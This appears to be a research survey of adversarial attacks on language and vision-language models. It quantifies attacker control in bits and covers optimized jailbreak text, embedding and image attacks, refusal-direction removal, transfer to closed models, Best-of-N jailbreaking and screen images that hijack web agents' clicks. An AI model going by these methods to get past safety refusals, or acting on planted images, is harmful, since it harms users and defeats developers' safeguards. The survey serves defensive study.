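| 3,072 color values, budget of 8/255 | How developers trained the network | Robust accuracy from 0% to over 70% |
| One embedding of 2,048 numbers | Phi-1 or Pythia-1.4B | 43 or 128 output tokens |
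| One embedding of 2,048 numbers | One layer or eight layers of SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 or 455 output tokens |

Newer language models seem to be another example, but much of their advantage over older ones of the same width may come from how researchers optimized the vectors. The row for SmolLM2-1.7B is stronger evidence that the model itself matters, because the same researchers used the same type of text and search for both versions. Control can also grow more slowly than the number of dimensions, as it seemed to in Fort's multi-attack experiment on images.

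Salvatore and colleagues account for the robust networks by arguing that the attacker's control depends on the dimension of the perceptual manifold, which training can change, rather than the number of inputs, which it can't. This fits the data better, but the hypothesis loses much of its appeal, because anyone can count a model's inputs before attacking it, while estimating the dimension of its manifolds requires a search very similar to an attack.

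### A ceiling, but a poor predictor

The number of input dimensions sets a ceiling on the attacker's control, as long as each value has limited precision. The counting bound depends on the number of bits in the input, so a single number with unlimited precision could in principle select any text. For real inputs, no search or training method can raise the ceiling.

Below that ceiling, the number of input dimensions predicts how control changes better than it predicts how much control an attacker has. Within one language model, halving the number of embedding values an attacker can set roughly halves the output they can control, so one measurement allows a reasonable estimate for other attack sizes. The estimate doesn't carry over to other models or input channels, because training, depth, the encoder and the limits on how much each input value can change all affect how many input bits it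 takes to control one output bit. No theory yet predicts that number from a model's design, so researchers have to attack a new model to learn how much of its output an attacker can control.

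## How much control does a harmful result require?

Most harmful results require far less control than the strongest attacks have achieved. An attacker who wants one of N equally likely results has to supply log₂ N bits, so even a very damaging result can take only a few bits if there are few alternatives to rule out.

### Four results in bits

Flipping a yes-or-no decision takes 1 bit of control, and choosing one of sixteen tools takes 4. A web address takes more, because one wrong character can break it. *Gone in Six Characters* (2016) describes services that shorten links to a code of six letters or digits. About 57 billion such codes exist, so forcing a particular one takes 36 bits, plus a few for the name of the service. An attacker who owns a thousand short links and would accept any of them needs 10 bits fewer.

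A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, and the number of bits needed to specify it depends on how well the model can predict the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured an average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, or roughly 1 bit per character, so an average page takes about 3,000 bits. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps getting more predictable as a model reads more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters, and that poems are harder to predict than web pages.

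The table compares these requirements with the control each channel has given attackers in experiments. The best token search gave about 11 bits per token, one embedding in Llama-3.1-8B gave 4,500 bits, and one image gave 600 bits, which is the low estimate from the test with random words.

| Result | Bits needed | Optimized text tokens | Share of one embedding | Share of one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
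| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| One of sixteen tools | 4 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Six-character link code | 36 | 4 | 0.8% | 6% |
| Page of 500 words | about 3,000 | about 270 | 67% | 500% |

Only the page requires control near or beyond the limit of any channel. The figure of 270 tokens is an extrapolation from ten-token targets, but asking the model to repeat the page would take about 700 tokens and no search. The true maximum for an image may be higher than 600 bits.

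The first three rows assume that the alternatives start out equally likely, which is often wrong. If a model would comply with a harmful request once in a million tries, making it comply almost every time takes about 20 bits instead of 1, which is still only two tokens' worth.

In practice, attackers can also change some decisions with inputs that require no optimization. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that grade answers as right or wrong. GPT-4o marked answers made up only of punctuation, such as a single colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Two open models, each with about 70 billion parameters, accepted the phrase "Thought process:" as a correct answer in 60% to 90% of cases.

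A target that requires little control over the output also leaves an image attack with spare capacity. In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of a web page so that an agent viewing a screenshot of it would take one chosen action. The changes had to survive the conversion from page to screenshot. Because that conversion blocks gradients, they trained a second network to imitate it.

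### Why the first few tokens matter so much

An attacker rarely has to dictate a harmful answer, even one several pages long. Somebody who asks a model for dangerous instructions usually doesn't know them, so couldn't specify the text even with unlimited control. They only need the model to start answering. Dictating a whole page is mainly useful when the text is meant for somebody else, such as a reader who trusts the model.

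In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) optimized only for a harmful opening. They found that a model that begins this way generally continues that way without further control. In one of the exceptions, Vicuna, an open chat model, produced the target insult and then wrote that it was kidding.

Safety training helps explain why the opening of a response matters. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which cites *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), standard training often concentrates its effect on the first few tokens, so little of that effect remains once an attacker has forced them. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* by writing the start of the model's response for it. This often worked much better than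 the plain request, which succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models.

An attacker can also focus too much on the opening of the response. *Image Hijacks* reports that images trained to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests succeeded 92% of the time with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but only 64% of the time with no limit. The paper suggests that the unconstrained images made the model repeat the opening phrase from the training data without answering the question.

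Developers can increase the control an attacker needs by training models to resist later in the response as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Its method, which presents the training examples in stages, raised the average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The resulting models were also harder to attack by writing the start of their response.

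A model's activations may contain the information needed to stop a harmful answer at every point in that answer. Partway through a harmful response, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful text from harmless text, and the separation grew as the response got longer. The model had kept writing even though its activations could be used to identify the text as harmful.

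### Refusal and the single direction

The decision to refuse also turned out to have a simple form inside many models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each, they averaged the activations for harmful and for harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a set of candidate vectors from different layers and positions, from which they picked the most effective one. Calling that vector r̂ after scaling it to length 1, they removed it from every activation x:

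x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

With the vector removed, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and otherwise behaved much as before. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this removes just one of 4,096 independent directions. But the change applies at every layer and position, so it requires much more access than setting one embedding does. It was also no stronger than a good text attack. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, removing the direction worked for 79.2% of requests to Qwen 7B, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient, optimizing new text for each request, reached 79.5%. On Llama-2 7B with its default safety instructions, text did better, at 34.5% to 22.6%. (Without those instructions, removing the direction worked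 79.9% of the time.)

Arditi and colleagues also found that optimized text can suppress the same direction, so an attacker may not need access to activations to influence it.

Later work found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of up to five dimensions containing directions that control refusal in every model it tested. *Minionese* (2026) describes research by Zhao and colleagues that separated refusal from a model's recognition of harm. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful.

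Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including requests that were unsafe, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different categories were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them increased refusals in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories. One direction was therefore enough on these models for an attacker who only wants to get past safety refusals.

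Changing a model's activations along a single direction isn't always enough to overcome refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions on GPT-OSS-20B. The best usable one reversed only 4% of refusals. Another removed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent.

Training may explain the difference. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the concentrated refusal direction in a small OLMo-2 model to training examples whose refusals repeatedly started with the same words. More varied openings could spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), models trained on longer refusals still refused over 90% of harmful requests after a refusal direction was removed. The same removal cut refusal rates in ordinary models by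 70 to 80 percentage points.

These defenses may not hold against an attacker who removes several directions. *INSEP* (2026) reports that such attacks broke one defense that had withstood the removal of a single direction. The single-direction finding was therefore too simple, but even five directions are a tiny share of the thousands in an activation, so an attacker may still need to change very little.

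### Text against images

The clearest way to compare channels is to attack the same model with the same goal through each. Carlini and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They gave two text-search methods 30 tokens to make a model write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. On Vicuna, the better method succeeded 6% to 8% of the time. Image attacks succeeded every time, within 500 steps, on all the vision-language models they tested, two of which used Vicuna as their language model.

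Limited prompt capacity can't explain the gap, because thirty tokens from Vicuna's vocabulary carry about 450 bits and the longest target took 45 bits. To test whether the search methods were missing prompts that worked, Carlini and colleagues built test cases for GPT-2 that they knew had a solution. They tried huge numbers of prompts and kept targets that roughly one prompt in a million produced. The better search method solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Carlini and colleagues predicted that stronger search methods would break text-only models too.

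Greedy Coordinate Gradient appeared later that year. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had a success rate of 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2. But the attack aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests, which leaves them more freedom than having to produce a fixed phrase.

*Image Hijacks* used that stronger text attack and kept the model and goals the same. The table gives the best result for each channel.

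| Goal on LLaVA | 32 optimized text tokens | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with a harmful request | 82% | 92% |
| Write one exact sentence | 13.5% | 100% |
| Copy the user's text into a command | 0% | 100% |

Image attacks have a small advantage over text attacks when the model can supply most of the answer, and a large one when every character must be correct. For the first goal, the advantage may be even smaller than the results suggest, because the test had only 100 requests and the image figure is the best of several budgets. At a budget of 4/255, images succeeded 76% of the time, less often than text. For the third goal, the text attack often produced parts of the command but failed to fill in the user's words correctly.

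A later test found that images had a clearer advantage over text even at getting models to comply. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina et al., 2025) optimized one image to make models begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here it is" whatever the request. The image succeeded up to 93% of the time on some models and beat text prompts that also had to work on every request.

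### Tokens against embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker set embeddings freely, again aiming for a response that opened by agreeing to a harmful request. Attacks on individual requests succeeded 100% of the time on nearly every model and took nine steps on average to produce that opening. The researchers estimate that this is about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks. The success rate is generous because it counts an attack as successful if any attempt during the optimization worked.

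One embedding was usually enough. Adding more helped on Llama 2 but made little difference on the other models, except that the success rate of a single attack used for all requests fell from 87.1% to 71.2% on Vicuna. More embeddings also hurt when Schwinn and colleagues tried to recover facts about Harry Potter that developers had trained a model to forget. The model answered 25.5% of questions correctly with one embedding per question, but only 20% with twenty embeddings. They suspect that the larger attacks fit the target opening too closely, which suggests that too much control over how a response begins can hurt an attacker who needs the model to supply the answer.

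Beyer and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2025, covering 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. Their text attacker combined six methods and tried 727 prompts per request, which took 1,731 seconds on one processor. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds, making it roughly 350 times faster. This ratio is well below the earlier estimate, but that estimate did not compare running times for a whole set of attacks.

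The success rate of embedding attacks on a model was a good predictor of the success rate of the six text attacks. With enough requests, the success rate of unmodified prompts predicted the models' ranking even better (a rank correlation of 0.94). This suggests that much of the weakness lies in how the model handles harmful requests, whichever channel the attacker uses.

Part of the extra effort that text attacks require can also come from the rules of the test. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), token attacks on five model architectures took longer than embedding attacks because the researchers had to check that each altered question kept its meaning.

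### What do newer comparisons find?

Recent studies disagree about which channel is strongest, largely because they use images and sound in different ways. Continuous channels are usually stronger when attackers optimize the signal itself. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) found that text attacks were generally less effective than image attacks on models that match or classify content, while audio attacks did about as well as image attacks. The text attacks could change only 10% of the tokens.

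When an image or recording only carries words, text often works as well or better. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested five models that accept text, images and sound, and text jailbreaks had the highest average success rate. Reading those jailbreaks aloud worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) put the same false answer in a text prompt, in speech or in writing shown in a video. On questions about what a video showed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the false answer 59% of the time with the text prompt, 50% with writing in the video and 24% with speech. On another set of questions, the text prompt was also strongest against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (47%), but writing in the video was strongest against Gemini 3.7 Flash (57%).

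The ranking can also change with the form of the request. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was more vulnerable to a coded request in an image than to a similar one in text. But requests hidden in analogies succeeded less often as pictures than as text on every model. On GPT-5.2, the success rate was 24.5% with text and 13.2% with pictures. The pictures were harder to understand, and some attacks failed because the model misread the request.

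The evidence is also mixed for agents that act on a user's behalf. *MIRAGE* (2026), which introduces an image attack on web agents, reports that controlling which on-screen item the agent selects is difficult with text attacks. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) found that attacks that changed only the image or only the text were too weak, and that changing both worked best.

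### Does the extra control matter?

Continuous channels supply far more control than text, but text already has enough capacity for most harmful results. A decision, a tool or a link fits into a few tokens, and adding embeddings beyond the first usually did little for attackers who wanted compliance. Only long, exact text needs the capacity of an embedding or several images.

Continuous channels make attacks easier. An attacker can use gradients to find a working image or embedding in a few steps or seconds, while a token search may take half an hour or miss a solution that exists. This advantage shrinks as token search improves, and it doesn't apply when the attacker can get the same result by asking in ordinary words.

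Spare capacity could become more important as models get harder to attack. If training spreads refusal over more directions and more of the response, attackers have to change more at once, and a channel with thousands of unused bits gives them more room to do so. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers some support for this. The attacker set soft tokens to make a model answer multiplication problems with the correct result plus one, so the model had to compute the product and then change it. When the size of the soft-token vectors was limited, giving the model more time to reason made the attack less successful, but enough soft tokens often overcame the extra reasoning. Without that limit, a few soft tokens brought success close to 100%.

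## How much of this control survives without access to the model's weights?

Nearly all the capacity figures so far come from attackers who could compute gradients through the model. These results show that a suitable input exists, but an attacker without the weights still has to find one, or build it on another model and hope it transfers to the target. Such attackers have changed what models report about an image and obtained harmful answers, but they have rarely made a model output exact text of their choosing.

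### Finding an input that works

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient for all 150,528 color values of a 224 by 224 image in one backward pass. An attacker who sees only the model's scores could estimate the same gradient by changing one value at a time, but that takes about 150,000 queries per step, or 75 million for a 500-step attack. Changing many values at once in random directions gives a rougher estimate from fewer queries. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) still describes attacks that estimate gradients this way as typically time-consuming.

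Token attacks lose less without the weights, because the attacker has to run the model on candidate substitutions anyway. Token search is hard even with full access, since deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete in the worst case. Embedding attacks can run hundreds of times faster than text attacks, but much of that speedup comes from gradients, and an attacker who can't compute gradients loses that part.

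### Access to the encoder alone

Zini and colleagues tested attacks through the vision encoder alone. They took 1,000 random pairs of photographs and used 50 optimization steps to move one photograph's vectors toward the other's. A separate language model then judged whether the attacked model's one-sentence description matched the target photograph.

| Perturbation budget | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
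|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 13/255 | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| about 26/255 | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 51/255 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

Phi-3.5-Vision resisted targeted attacks at every pixel-change budget, so the size of the changes probably doesn't explain its resistance. Its encoder wasn't hard to disturb, since untargeted attacks on it nearly always worked. The targeted attack could move the image's vectors away from their original values but couldn't make the model describe the target. Zini and colleagues suggest studying the architecture further.

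The short search may explain part of the spread. Zhang and colleagues, who also pulled an image's vectors toward those of a target picture, fully replaced the content for Qwen2.5-VL in 66% of cases at only 8/255. They used different images and a different test, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 50 steps were too few for some models.

Attacking only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds per image, while optimizing through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success. That failure probably reflects the particular setup, since *Attention Hijacking* forced exact sentences by optimizing through the whole of a larger Qwen2.5-VL model. Attacking only the encoder saves more computation as the language model gets larger. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen shares its encoder with the 3-billion-parameter version, and the encoder makes up only 0.9% of the larger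 version's parameters. Zini and colleagues did not test whether their images work on both versions.

### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

An attacker who has no part of the target model can optimize an input on open models and then use it on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models, with images optimized to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. The optimization always succeeded on the attacked model within 500 gradient steps, but the images almost never worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting images still failed on models outside the group.

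Attacks transferred only between near copies. Four of the models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data. An image built for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Changing the order in which developers trained the model's parts blocked transfer completely. An attack on eight near copies worked almost perfectly on a ninth, except when the training order differed.

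Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the optimizer too many degrees of freedom. There are roughly 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, but about 10^2,000,000 possible 512 by 512 images. The optimizer may therefore be able to exploit a separate weakness in each of eight models without finding one that a ninth model shares.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, in which transfer depends on where the attack enters the model. Suppose a model computes a score w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. A second model computes the same function but stores its representation as Q⁻¹φ(x), with its readout adjusted to match. Any change to x changes both scores equally. A vector δ added to the representation changes the first model's score by w · δ but the second's by w · (Qδ).

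If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first model, the second model's score is equally likely to move in either direction. Let R be the ratio of the second effect to the first. For a representation of H numbers, the average size of R is about √(2/(πH)), and the chance of an effect of at least a given size t is limited by

Pr[|R| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

If two models' representations have 4,096 dimensions and differ by a random rotation, an attack built on the first model has, on average, 1.2% as much effect on the second. The chance of it having at least 10% as much effect is below three in a billion. In this simple setting, extra dimensions give an attacker more control over one model but make the attack less likely to transfer to another. Real models learn from similar data, so their representations may not differ by a random rotation.

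Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly fit this account. Soft prompts of 80 embeddings jailbroke the attacked language model but had little effect on others of the same width. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that were fine-tuned by different amounts and in different ways, often without losing effectiveness. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. The soft-prompt attacks varied a lot between random seeds, so these results are less certain. Text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models transferred to 14 others with success rates from 0% to 100%.

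On this view, an image acts on the language model like a change to its activations, because each model's projector translates images differently. When Gupta and colleagues optimized the projector's output vectors, the attacks transferred. Those vectors have far more degrees of freedom than a short prompt, so having many degrees of freedom doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

### What transfers to closed models

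Image attacks began to work on closed models when researchers optimized for the meaning of the image instead of the model's answer. These attacks alter an image so that its embeddings in several open encoders move closer to those of a target picture, which favors changes that affect the encoders similarly. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) uses three versions of CLIP and reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

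*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach and reports better results than earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. The attack also matches small regions of the two pictures, and it varies brightness and color during optimization so that it relies less on the quirks of any one encoder.

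The attack in Yuan, Mao and colleagues' *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also beat earlier attacks on every closed model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model described both the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the descriptions were. A similarity above 0.5 counted as success, which is a lenient test. An earlier version of the attack in Jia and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) succeeded on GPT-4.1 37.1% of the time at one strict threshold but only 12.1% of the time at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.9, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

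Partial credit can also make an attack seem to transfer when it mostly fails. Xie and colleagues gave an attack half a point when the model's description was wrong but did not match the target. Their attack scored 98.4% on a small captioning model and 14.5% on LLaVA-7B, which they report it fooled 28.4% of the time. If that 28.4% includes the cases where the model described the target, those cases were less than 1% of the total, and nearly all of the 14.5% score came from half points.

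Getting a closed model to comply with harmful requests has been harder, though not impossible. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) built images on Qwen-VL with a budget of 32/255 and tested them on older closed models. The average success rate was 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are much higher than the 2024 study would suggest, but they varied widely with the set of requests, from 11% to 59% on Gemini alone.

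Transferred text has had similar success but works less well on newer models. The best attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) worked for 47% of requests on GPT-4.1 but only 19% on GPT-5, where most rival methods scored zero. In many of the failures, the model had apparently begun a harmful answer before a separate filter blocked it. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered images and text together, also found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models.

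### Trying many random variations

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers can still keep trying variations of a request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly varied each of 159 harmful requests until the model complied or they reached a limit. They scrambled letters and randomized capitalization in text, changed the font, color and position of requests written in images, and altered the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken ones. The table shows how many requests succeeded within 7,200 tries.

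| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |

Image attacks did worse than text attacks on every model, although an image nominally carries far more bits. Random changes to a font or background use very little of that capacity, because the request has to stay legible to the model. Audio attacks did better than text attacks on both Gemini models, so continuous inputs aren't always weaker for this kind of attacker.

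Success rose with the number of tries N roughly according to a power law:

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b).

Hughes and colleagues found similar values of b for many models, while a varied much more. Their text results at 100 and 10,000 tries imply that b ranges from about 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini. If b is 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the left side of the equation, which raises a success rate of 50% to 71%. Fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the final success rates with average errors of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio.

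A slow rise like this can come from differences between requests. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, the share still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − pᵢ)^N. The easy requests tend to succeed early, so the rise slows as mostly hard ones remain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reanalyzed such attacks and found that success does not follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported that improvement becomes exponential at large N, but *Escaping Alignment* finds this consistent with the limited number of requests in the datasets. Once only a few requests remain, the easiest of them largely determines how fast the unbroken share falls.

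Random tries give an attacker only a little control. If a random variation produces the desired result with probability p, N tries produce it with probability at most Np, a gain of at most log₂ N bits. Ten thousand tries therefore give at most about 13 bits, however many values the input has. That is enough to choose one of sixteen tools or to get an answer the model gives once in several thousand attempts. Forcing one particular six-character link code, which takes 36 bits, would need tens of billions of tries. An attacker who learns from earlier answers can exceed this limit.

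The inputs that succeeded were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted them, the text inputs produced harmful answers only 30% of the time, the image inputs 25% and the audio inputs 15%. This may matter little to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. Getting harmful answers to half of the requests cost about $9 on GPT-4o and about $3,400 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Attack compute and defense compute

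Using more compute for an attack also helps when the search is less random. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to about 12 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. They used three methods that add tokens to a prompt: Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search that needs no gradients, and random tokens. Success rose smoothly with compute. Larger models were not reliably harder to attack unless they had received safety training.

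The defense was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. In one spam detection test, the defender used 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain the model. This training cut the success rate of an attacker using a tenth of the defender's compute on each message from about 50% to less than 10%.

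Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender used more. At every model size, when the defender's compute doubled, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep up. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the upper hand if the trend continues. Adversarial training on larger models needed fewer examples but more compute.

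Most of these tests used a classifier with two possible answers, so the attacker needed only one bit of control. Howe and colleagues' single test of free-form answers, on harmful requests, gave similar results for attack scaling but did not include adversarial training. Adversarial training protected the spam classifier poorly against attacks placed at the start of the prompt instead of the end. Finding training examples by altering activations could take less compute than searching for tokens, which would favor the defender, who always has the weights.

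### Does precise control transfer worst?

The attacks that give the most control over one model have generally transferred badly. Free embeddings can make a model output hundreds of chosen tokens, but soft prompts mostly fail on independently developed models. Images can make the model they were built for output 60 random words, but transferred images usually control only what subject a closed model sees in the picture. Picking one of the 1,000 target pictures in Yuan and colleagues' test takes about 10 bits, while specifying 60 random words takes at least 600. Transferred images may be able to convey more than 10 bits, since the test was not designed to find the maximum.

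Exact text also transferred less well in Chen and colleagues' audio test, where a chosen web link transferred far less often than most other goals. A plausible reason is that different models learn similar meanings, while an exact string depends on small differences in score at every token. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes its transfer between text models to optimizing for meaning instead of specific wording. However, its results are mixed. On plain harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo, its attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 42% for an older method.

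Some of the drop at the stricter similarity thresholds may come from the test, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture can use different words and score below 0.9. A better experiment would optimize images for random word sequences of increasing length on several open models and then measure how many words a new model reproduces exactly.

Near copies of a model are the main exception. Soft prompts kept much of their effect across fine-tuned versions of one model, and attacks built on a group of closely related vision-language models transferred almost fully to another. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights private, an attacker can build attacks using the public original and may keep much of the control that full access would give.

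## Where do multimodal and agentic systems accept continuous inputs from outsiders?

Outsiders can already put images and recordings where AI agents will process them, and can print patterns that a robot's camera will capture. They can rarely set embeddings or activations directly, although newer designs for memory and for communication between agents do pass such vectors around. The table lists the main routes and the processing that limits how precisely an attacker can set the model's input.

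| System | What an outsider can alter | Processing before the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agent | Part of the screen, through an image on a website or a desktop background | Compression by the website, screenshot, resizing, image encoder |
| Voice agent that receives files | The samples of a recording | Compression, resampling, audio encoder |
| Voice agent with a microphone | Sounds in the room | Loudspeaker, room acoustics and microphone, then the same steps as for a file |
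| Robot | A printed pattern or an object in view | Printing, lighting, viewing angle, objects in the way, camera, image encoder |
| Service that accepts embeddings | Every number in a vector | None |
| Latent memory | The text of a stored document | Text encoder, mixing with other documents |
| Agents that share activations | Text that another agent reads, or all the activations if the attacker runs that agent | None between copies of one model, a learned conversion between different models |

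### Images on a screen

Computer-use agents work from screenshots, so anyone whose picture appears on the screen controls some of the pixels. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested an early attack of this kind with 200 tasks on test copies of shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The attacker was an ordinary user who could alter one image of their own, such as a product photo. The image took up less than 5% of the page's pixels, and each pixel value could change by at most 16 on a 256-level scale.

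The attack succeeded up to 67% of the time, but the highest rates depended on a small open model that some agents used to caption images. The attacker could optimize against that model's weights, and its captions then delivered the attacker's message to the main model as text. With GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of the captions carried the message and 31% of the attacks succeeded. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attacker had to optimize on open image encoders instead, and success fell to 19%. Without captions, it fell to 10%.

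In a simplified test of the encoder-based attack, enlarging the image from 128 to 256 pixels and shrinking the screenshot from 2,048 to 512 pixels raised the success rate from 29% to 55%. These rates fell to 13% and 38% when other text on the page correctly described the original image.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) let the attacker control more of the screen but set a stricter goal. The patch covered about a seventh of the screenshot, either in the middle of a desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. The attack succeeded only if the agent, built on an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, output a complete harmful program of 33 or 52 tokens exactly as the attacker had written it.

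Before the image reached the model, a separate program drew numbered boxes around the items on the screen, so the researchers placed the patch where no boxes appeared. They rounded the patch's values to whole numbers and used a differentiable approximation of the agent's resizing step. The model's input also included about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens of instructions and screen descriptions, which the attacker didn't control.

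A patch optimized for one request on one screen always worked there but never worked on a different screen. Optimizing across 12 requests and 12 screens fixed this, but took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. These patches succeeded every time on new requests and screens under greedy decoding, and 75% to 90% of the time when the model sampled its output. When the agent encountered the patch partway through a task, success on new screens fell to between 42% and 67% under greedy decoding. As with other image attacks, a patch built for three models failed on a fourth from the same family.

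Resizing removes many of the attacker's degrees of freedom but leaves far more than this attack needs. A seventh of a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot contains about 890,000 color values, and about 220,000 remain if the agent halves the width and height. Specifying the 52-token program takes at most 880 bits, or 0.004 bits per remaining value.

### From the model's answer to the click

An agent usually acts only on a short command in its model's output, such as a click on item 21, and looks up which item on the page has that number. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* counts an attack as successful only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. That item's number can change whenever the page loads, so an image that always makes the model answer "21" may cause a click on someone else's product.

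The paper's attack, WebMirage, assumes the attacker can alter one third-party image, such as a product thumbnail, within a budget of 16/255. During optimization, it rearranges the page and updates the target number each time. It also analyzes the agent's code to find which words of the answer affect the click, reducing the number of tokens it had to control by 87%.

Across 2,250 tasks, WebMirage caused the intended click 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. A version of Wu and colleagues' method scored 9% to 16%. This comparison somewhat favors WebMirage, because Wu and colleagues designed their method to change a caption or an explanation, not the final click.

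The 91.9% comes from page layouts that the attacker used for optimization. On new layouts, success fell by another 2 to 8 percentage points. On home-service sites, where thumbnails tended to be smaller, success was also lower, at 69% to 80% depending on the model. After choosing the attacker's item, the agent usually completed the purchase or booking.

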